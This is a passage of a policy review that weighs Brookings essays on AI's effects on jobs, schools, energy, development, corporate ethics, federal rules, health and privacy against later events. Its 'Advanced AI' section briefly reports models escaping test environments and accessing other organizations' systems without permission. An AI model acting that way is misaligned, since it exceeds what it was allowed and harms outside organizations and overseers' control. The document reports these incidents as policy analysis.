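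They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT came out, too soon for many employers to have reorganized around it. RAISE US has some interest in making the problem look large, which makes the caution about causes more convincing. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for training and education and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

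The evidence on young workers points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Muro and colleagues had also expected young workers to face the most disruption, but they had food preparation and serving jobs in mind.

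Low-paid workers may still turn out to be the largest group affected. In *Workforce in motion*, a newer McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations. They expect more than 70 percent of the declining employment to be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, retail and transportation. Office support jobs are often white-collar but badly paid, so this forecast is compatible with the recent figures. But it is still a forecast, and it comes from the same institute that supplied Muro's original scores.

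### Muro's remedies and what became of them

Muro wanted to start with training that employers help to design. His example is SkillUp, a program in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, in which local firms work out what skills they will need and then train people for those jobs. He also wanted to help lagging firms adopt automation and AI, since a region whose firms fall behind can lose work to other regions. His model is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal network that had advised small and medium-sized manufacturers for 30 years, and he wanted to extend its approach to services.

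His boldest proposal was to create growth poles, metro areas whose growth would lift the surrounding region. He criticized governments for usually giving small grants to many struggling places, few of which have much prospect of recovery. He wanted a competition to select about ten promising mid-sized metro areas, which would receive research money, tax benefits and infrastructure, along with investment from states and companies. For the hardest-hit places, he suggested hiring subsidies, limited to new hires so that employers couldn't collect them for existing staff.

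Congress adopted something similar in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which authorized $10 billion over five years for regional technology hubs, but it then provided only a small part of the money. The Commerce Department designated 31 hubs in October 2023 and awarded 12 of them a total of $504 million in July 2024, an average of $42 million each. In May 2025 it canceled about $210 million in awards to six other hubs and promised a new competition. Grants of this size are closer to the policy Muro criticized than to the one he proposed, so they provide little evidence about whether growth poles would work.

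Brookings' June 2026 framework covers a wider range of policies than Muro's essay. Its "brakes" slow job automation without discouraging the use of AI in general, as when Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers. "Steers" influence workers' and employers' choices, for example through a tax code that no longer favors software over people. "Buffers" reduce the harm from lost income, and "shifts" change the role of paid work, perhaps through a shorter work week or a public share in the wealth AI creates. Muro's essay proposes no brakes and comes closest to a shift when it briefly mentions job guarantees.

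The framework is also less optimistic about retraining, which does not in itself create good jobs. It notes that there is no consensus on how AI has affected employment so far, and recommends preparing several kinds of policy at once instead of waiting for a consensus.

### What schools should teach

In her Brookings essay, Elizabeth Mann Levesque recommends that schools teach critical thinking, problem solving and teamwork in every subject, because jobs that need these skills seemed the hardest to automate. She considers science and mathematics important but not sufficient. She also wants colleges to partner with employers, and displaced workers to have career centers and online tools that match job openings with courses.

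A footnote lists the kinds of work that McKinsey thought had the least potential for automation, including creative tasks, applying expertise to decisions and explaining services to customers from a call center. Language models now do some of all three. But Levesque's advice depends only partly on that list, since she also valued these skills as a basis for independent thinking in any career. Her warning about inequality doesn't depend on it. She warned that the schools best able to prepare pupils for change tend to serve richer families, and that publishing information about colleges and earnings alone does little for students from poorer families.

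Allen's essay, which Policy Commons dates to January 31, 2019, treats education as a matter of national security. He argues that American schools, which trained the engineers who helped win the Cold War, must now emphasize AI, data analysis and supercomputing, or the country risks "national strategic subservience." He calls for a national education strategy and a program to bring the internet to every citizen. He says today's teachers are not ready, but gives few details of what they should teach. Levesque had warned against such narrow goals, because schools also prepare people for civic life. Allen discloses that he held board positions at two companies in the field, Amida Technology and SparkCognition.

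Both authors expected AI to help teachers tailor lessons to each pupil, and worried mainly about who would miss out. Brookings has since become more wary. Its year-long study concluded that generative AI's potential harms to young people's learning and development currently outweigh its benefits, according to NEPC's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026).

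The Brookings essay on student placement discusses software that cities were already using. Under the deferred acceptance algorithm, parents have no reason to rank schools tactically, since missing a first choice doesn't hurt a child's chances at the second. But parents who don't know this may rank a safer school first, and their child may lose a place they could have had at the school they preferred.

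An algorithm also cannot create more seats at good schools. In the first year of Chicago's system, about half of applicants missed their first choice and 19 percent got none of their top three. Kasman and Valant worry that disappointed parents will press for changes. They note that relatively wealthy parents have campaigned to give priority to children who live near a school, which restores the link between a family's address and its schools. People can also bypass the software. Two heads of the Washington, D.C., school system left amid controversy after one favored acquaintances and the other favored his own child. Kasman and Valant recommend simulating how families and schools would respond to a new rule before adopting it, as San Francisco had done.

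### Energy and climate

David Victor's Brookings essay considers how AI could affect energy supply, energy demand, the study of climate impacts and efforts to adapt to them.

AI can lower the cost of supplying energy by mapping underground oil and gas or by turning wind turbines to catch more wind. It seemed to Victor that oil and gas were benefiting more at the time, because shale drilling depends on mapping complex underground reservoirs. AI could also adjust a household's power use as prices change. In California the price may fall below zero at midday, when solar output peaks, and jump at sunset, but few people want to track it themselves. Reminders and new default settings on thermostats had already cut energy use by up to a few percent. Victor expected automated systems to save more, though far less than the 60 to 100 percent cut in emissions needed to stop global warming.

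His main argument is that efficient markets won't make that cut by themselves. They give people more of what they want at current prices, but those prices leave out the damage from carbon dioxide. If AI makes oil cheaper to extract, companies in an efficient market will sell more of it. Governments have to correct the price, and Victor saw no sign that AI had made this politically easier. But AI could make the correction more effective. One objection to a carbon tax is that people often don't respond to prices. Software that responds for them would weaken the case for direct regulation.

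AI could also improve local forecasts of climate damage by checking them against insurance claims, disease outbreaks and other records of actual effects. Better estimates of rare, extreme events would help with adaptation, since those events cause most of the damage and local officials seldom have the expertise to plan for them. Victor thought that political support for paying for adaptation may be harder to win as its cost becomes clearer.

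The essay does not discuss AI's own electricity use. This was easy to overlook in 2018, when efficiency gains had kept growth in data centers' total use slow for years. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

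That would be roughly 3 percent of the world's electricity, about as much as Victor's reminders and thermostat settings might save if everyone used them. He thought AI's effect on demand was "easier to pin down" than its effect on supply, but that is no longer true. His main argument also applies to data centers, because the emissions from their electricity depend on how utilities generate it, which depends on policy.

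### Data for poorer countries

Victor expected climate change to hurt poor communities most, and hoped they would also benefit most from cheap, local advice. In *Using big data and artificial intelligence to accelerate global development* (November 2018), Jennifer Cohen and Homi Kharas examine a more basic problem, which is that governments and aid agencies often don't know where the poorest people live. Household surveys are slow and expensive, and 39 African countries each conducted fewer than two between 2000 and 2010, too few to show a trend.

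Satellites can supply some of the missing information. Night lights tend to increase with economic output, and Aleppo's lights almost disappeared from images of Syria between 2012 and 2016. But night lights are a less reliable measure in the poorest areas, where there is little light to detect, and in rich cities, where the light is brighter than the sensor can record.

Cohen and Kharas describe how Neal Jean and colleagues at Stanford found a way in 2016 to estimate poverty in places that surveys had not covered. The researchers took a neural network that could already recognize objects in ordinary photographs and trained it to predict, from a daytime satellite image, how bright the same place would be at night. To do this, the network had to detect features on the ground that correlate with economic activity. The researchers then worked out how those features related to household spending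 and assets in surveyed places, and used those relationships to estimate poverty elsewhere. In five African countries, this worked better than night lights or phone records alone.

Cohen and Kharas want telephone companies to share data, under ethical rules, as a condition of their licenses. They want rich countries to provide satellite images free or almost free. They also want development agencies to correct projects while they are running, because evaluations now often come years after a project ends. They recognize that phone records raise privacy concerns and can miss vulnerable people.

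Togo tried much of this during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its Novissi program used satellite images to find the poorest areas and phone records to find the poorest people in them, then sent them cash by phone. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that this approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. The paper also calculated that a complete register of households, which Togo didn't have, would have worked even better.

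The new methods still need surveys, because a satellite can't record what a family spends. Jean and colleagues relied partly on the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the US Agency for International Development supported. The Trump administration ended that support in early 2025.

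## Company ethics, federal rules, health care and privacy

Most of the Blueprint essays advise governments, but Darrell West's essay of September 13, 2018, advises the companies that write the software. He calls them "digital sovereigns" because their code and terms of service act as rules for everyone who uses their products. William Galston, a political theorist at Brookings, argued in a companion essay published the same day that companies could not do the job alone. Their disagreement still matters because the federal government continues to rely mainly on AI companies to police themselves.

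### Five dilemmas and six steps

West begins with dual-use technology, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. The same facial recognition program can find a lost child or track everyone at a protest, so he judges a technology mainly by who uses it and for what. He discusses five areas of dispute.

- **Weapons.** Google had promised not to build AI weapons, while Palantir had won at least $1.2 billion in federal contracts since 2009, many of them with defense and intelligence agencies. West warns the United States against "unilateral disarmament" while its rivals press ahead.
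- **Policing and borders.** The head of Kairos, a facial recognition firm, refused to sell to any government agency. McKinsey stopped working for the immigration agencies after its employees objected.
- **Surveillance.** China had an estimated 200 million video cameras. In the United States, Amazon sold its Rekognition software to police but said it would cut off customers who abused it.
- **Racial bias.** Programs that learn mostly from white faces do badly on others.
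- **Social credit.** West describes a Chinese score that can keep people off trains or out of good schools without their knowing why. In practice China had a patchwork of blacklists and local trials, and no single national score for each citizen.

West takes a firm position only on weapons. On other issues he mostly reports what companies had decided, then recommends six steps that any company could take. He says companies should hire ethicists who report to the board each year, publish a code of ethics, and set up a review board to examine products and government contracts. They should also keep audit trails, train staff in the social effects of their work, and compensate people their products harm, whether through the courts, arbitration or negotiation.

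### How the steps would work for facial recognition

West doesn't apply the steps to a particular product. Suppose a company wants to sell a police department facial recognition software that compares pictures from shop cameras with 100,000 mugshots. If the program wrongly matches one in every 10,000 pairs of different people, each search will produce about ten false matches, even when the culprit's photo isn't in the collection. A review board that saw this figure before the sale could reject the contract or set conditions, such as a ban on arresting anyone because of a match alone.

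The review board would need error rates for the task the police want the software to do. West writes that some systems misidentified darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, but that figure comes from a study of programs that classified faces as male or female. It is good evidence of unequal performance, but it doesn't measure how often the software would pick the wrong mugshot.

The audit trail would record which photos the developers used, how the program performed for each group, and who approved the sale. It would also record who chose the threshold, the similarity score above which the program reports a match. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Rekognition at its default threshold of 80 percent, and the program matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that police should use a higher setting. An audit trail could establish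 who chose the default and whether anyone warned customers about it.

West wants these records partly for lawsuits, because he expects product liability law to settle who pays for harm. But his audit trail covers only the choices made during development, and a wrongly accused person would also need a log of the police department's searches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after a program matched a blurry image of the thief with Williams's old driver's license photo. Williams sued the city, and a 2024 settlement barred its police from making arrests based on a match alone. That is one of the conditions a review board could have proposed at the start, but West says only that companies should consult their boards, which leaves managers free to overrule them.

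### The August 2018 survey

West also polled 2,000 adult internet users for Brookings from August 19 to 21, 2018. The poll ran on Google Surveys, which donated the use of its platform, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and region. Brookings published the results with the wording of each question.

| Answer | Should AI technologies be developed for warfare? | The same, "if we know adversaries already are developing them" |
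|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 percent | 45 percent |
| No | 39 percent | 25 percent |
| Don't know | 32 percent | 30 percent |

The 15-point rise is far larger than the sampling error, about two points for a random sample of this size. Nearly all of the net change came from a fall in opposition, so many people's objection to military AI seems to have depended on what other countries were doing.

The poll does not show that news about adversaries changes people's minds. West writes that support rose when people were "told" that adversaries were developing such weapons, but the question only asked them to suppose it. Measuring the effect of the wording would have required asking each version of a separate, randomly chosen group, and the published method includes no mention of such a split. If the same people answered both questions, they may have taken the added clause as a hint to reconsider. Even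 with that clause, support was 45 percent, short of a majority. "AI for warfare" is also vague, since it could include both software that schedules truck repairs and a drone that chooses its own targets.

West emphasizes the poll's support for his six steps, which ranged from 54 to 67 percent. Hiring ethicists had the least support, but that was the only question that asked whether companies should "be required" to act. His essay leaves out the less convenient finding that only 11 percent of respondents thought company leaders should decide how AI is designed and deployed. Nine percent chose legislators, and half didn't know.

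### Self-regulation and Galston's objection

The case for letting companies lead is that they know the most and can act fastest. Their developers make many small choices that no law could list, and a company can turn away a customer without waiting for Congress. West treats legislation as a fallback if the steps he proposes fail, an idea he credits to Galston.

Galston takes a stronger position in *Why the government must help shape the future of AI*, where he calls self-regulation necessary but argues that it "will not be sufficient." He takes three reasons from Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president. Elected representatives should settle questions of broad public concern. Companies that follow voluntary rules can lose business to those that don't. And regulation has worked well for buyers and sellers in markets such as cars and medicines. The second reason is the most serious for West,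 because it implies that even a sincere company will come under pressure to drop its rules. West also misstates Smith's view, writing that Microsoft wanted facial recognition "left up to tech companies" before quoting Smith's request for government regulation.

Galston is also more specific about what the law should require. He wants police to obtain the equivalent of a search warrant before they use facial recognition to identify a particular person, but would let them search more freely for the perpetrators of a crime that has already happened. He considers the software's use in court suspect until it proves more accurate and less biased than human eyewitnesses, because people trust machines too readily. He cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The plane's course, speed and radio signal all showed that it was civilian,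 but none of the 18 people operating the ship's Aegis weapons system challenged the computer when it misidentified the plane. The human check in West's approach would also be of little use if the person doing the checking deferred to the machine.

Amazon's later conduct partly supports each of them. In June 2020 it stopped selling Rekognition to police for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. The company acted faster than the government, as West would expect, but police could still buy facial recognition software from its competitors.

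### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. The company let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the principles ruled out technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. West's essay quotes these principles as a leading example of a company code.

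Google removed both promises on February 4, 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the vague new language leaves room for weapons and surveillance. Google executives defended the change in a blog post by citing global competition for leadership in AI, a consideration similar to the one that had raised support in West's poll. Politics may also have mattered. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration.

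EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks. Some employees fought the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying senior colleagues and proposing a framework that no one evaluated. Turner also writes that managers said Google would not give in, but the company then quietly signed. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned over the company's military contracts.

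The pledge had some effect. It lasted more than six years, and because Google had published it, outsiders could see when it changed. But the company could withdraw it at will, which is the weakness Galston had identified. Google also dissolved an external ethics council in April 2019, nine days after announcing it.

### The White House accord of 2026

Voluntary promises have since become federal policy. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, that they would let outside experts test their systems before release. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

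1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

The four-layer design is stricter than West's, because his ethicists and review board would work inside the company and outsiders would see the audit trail mainly after something had gone wrong. However, the four layers include no remedy for people harmed by a model.

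The accord creates no legal duties, although it allows that laws may eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people doing roughly what West wanted ethicists to do, but they lacked the power to make anyone act on their warnings.

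On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone outside it had examined a model.

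### Advanced AI

All five of West's dilemmas concern what people do with AI, and he writes that the moral problem usually comes more from "the human use case" than from the technology. He also knew that some researchers worried about the behavior of AI systems themselves. He quotes a principle from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, that the goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values, and he reports that the mission of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, was to find "the path to safe artificial general intelligence."

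He leaves out two other Asilomar principles. One calls for efforts to plan for and reduce catastrophic or existential risks. The other says that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, a position that fits poorly with his warning about unilateral disarmament.

The first layer of the 2026 accord covers some human misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also requires companies to ensure that their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

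No customer had asked for this, so a review board that examined only buyers and their purposes would have missed it. West's audit trail would also have been of limited help because it records coding decisions, while a large model's behavior comes mostly from training. Developers therefore have to test the model and observe what it does. The accord's four layers don't address racial bias, police use of facial recognition or government surveillance, the problems that most concerned West.

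### Recommendations for the federal government

The April 2018 paper by West and Allen covers government in more detail. It makes nine recommendations, and the record since then is mixed.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Give researchers more data while protecting privacy | Partly adopted. A 2019 law made open publication the default for federal data, but companies still decide whether to share theirs. |
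| Spend more on unclassified AI research | Adopted. Annual spending rose from the $1.1 billion the paper cites to about $1.8 billion in 2023. |
| Promote digital education and workforce training | Partly adopted. A 2025 executive order promotes AI education in schools. |
| Create a federal AI advisory committee | Adopted in a law that Congress passed in January 2021. |
| Engage with state and local officials | Largely reversed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. |
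| Regulate broad objectives, not specific algorithms | Adopted in weak form. The White House issued principles for regulators in 2020, but they were not binding on companies. |
| Take bias seriously and extend discrimination law to digital platforms | Not adopted as law. In 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination. |
| Maintain human oversight and control | Partly adopted. White House rules from 2025 require it for federal agencies' own high-impact AI. |
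| Penalize malicious uses and promote cybersecurity | Partly adopted. A 2025 law made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. |

The advisory committee is the closest match. West and Allen supported a bill that would have given the committee 540 days to report, but they wanted to cut this to 180 because the field was moving fast. The bill failed, and the committee Congress eventually created published its first report in 2023, five years after their paper. Many people were asking for the same things, so there is little reason to credit the paper with the other successes.

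West and Allen opposed regulation of individual algorithms because they thought it would slow innovation, and they criticized European data rules on the same grounds. Amazon, which had an interest in the question, funded the paper. Brookings disclosed this and says donors don't influence its conclusions. The recommendation also has a practical difficulty, because a regulator that sets fairness as a broad objective can't find out whether a particular program meets it unless someone tests that program.

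### Health care

*Risks and remedies for artificial intelligence in health care*, by University of Michigan law professor Nicholson Price, belongs to Brookings' separate AI Governance series but raises many of the same issues. Price is most concerned about errors. A careless doctor harms a limited number of patients, but a flaw in a widely used program could injure thousands. Even accurate data can lead a program to make bad recommendations. Black patients receive less treatment for pain than white patients on average, so software that learns from patient records might recommend lower doses for Black patients. Price also warns against rejecting AI merely because it is imperfect, since mistakes are common in ordinary medicine too.

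Price recommends that government invest in better health data, that medical schools teach doctors how to judge the output of AI systems, and that medical AI be overseen more closely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical AI that companies sell, but usually not the tools that hospitals build for themselves or the software that allocates staff and beds. Price wants hospitals, insurers and professional bodies to oversee the systems that the FDA does not review.

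Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without FDA review, because it came as part of their records software. In 2021, researchers at Price's university reported that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at their hospital while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. The FDA has now authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but it still doesn't review some software that advises doctors, and in January 2026 it widened that exemption.

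### Privacy

Price also writes that AI can infer facts a patient never disclosed. A program might detect Parkinson's disease from the trembling of a computer mouse, and an insurer might want that information. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, often wouldn't protect it, because the law covers records held by doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not what a software company learns from how a customer moves a mouse.

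In his privacy paper of February 10, 2020, also from the AI Governance series, Kerry considers the wider problem that AI makes it faster and easier to use personal information intrusively. *Protecting privacy as AI evolves*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists discrimination, ethics and human control among the issues Kerry wanted policy to address. He prefers to do this through a general privacy law. In *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, Kerry (2023) argued that the proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act could provide a baseline for regulating AI, because it included rules on the fairness and accountability of algorithms.

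That bill passed a House committee 53–2 in 2022 but never reached a vote in the full House. In 2025 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was still calling for a comprehensive federal law in *Leveraging AI and Emerging Technology to Enhance Data Privacy and Security*. By then, about 20 states had passed general privacy laws. Washington State has gone further on health, with a 2023 law that also covers medical information a company infers from other data. Whether the person with the trembling mouse has any protection therefore depends largely on where they live.
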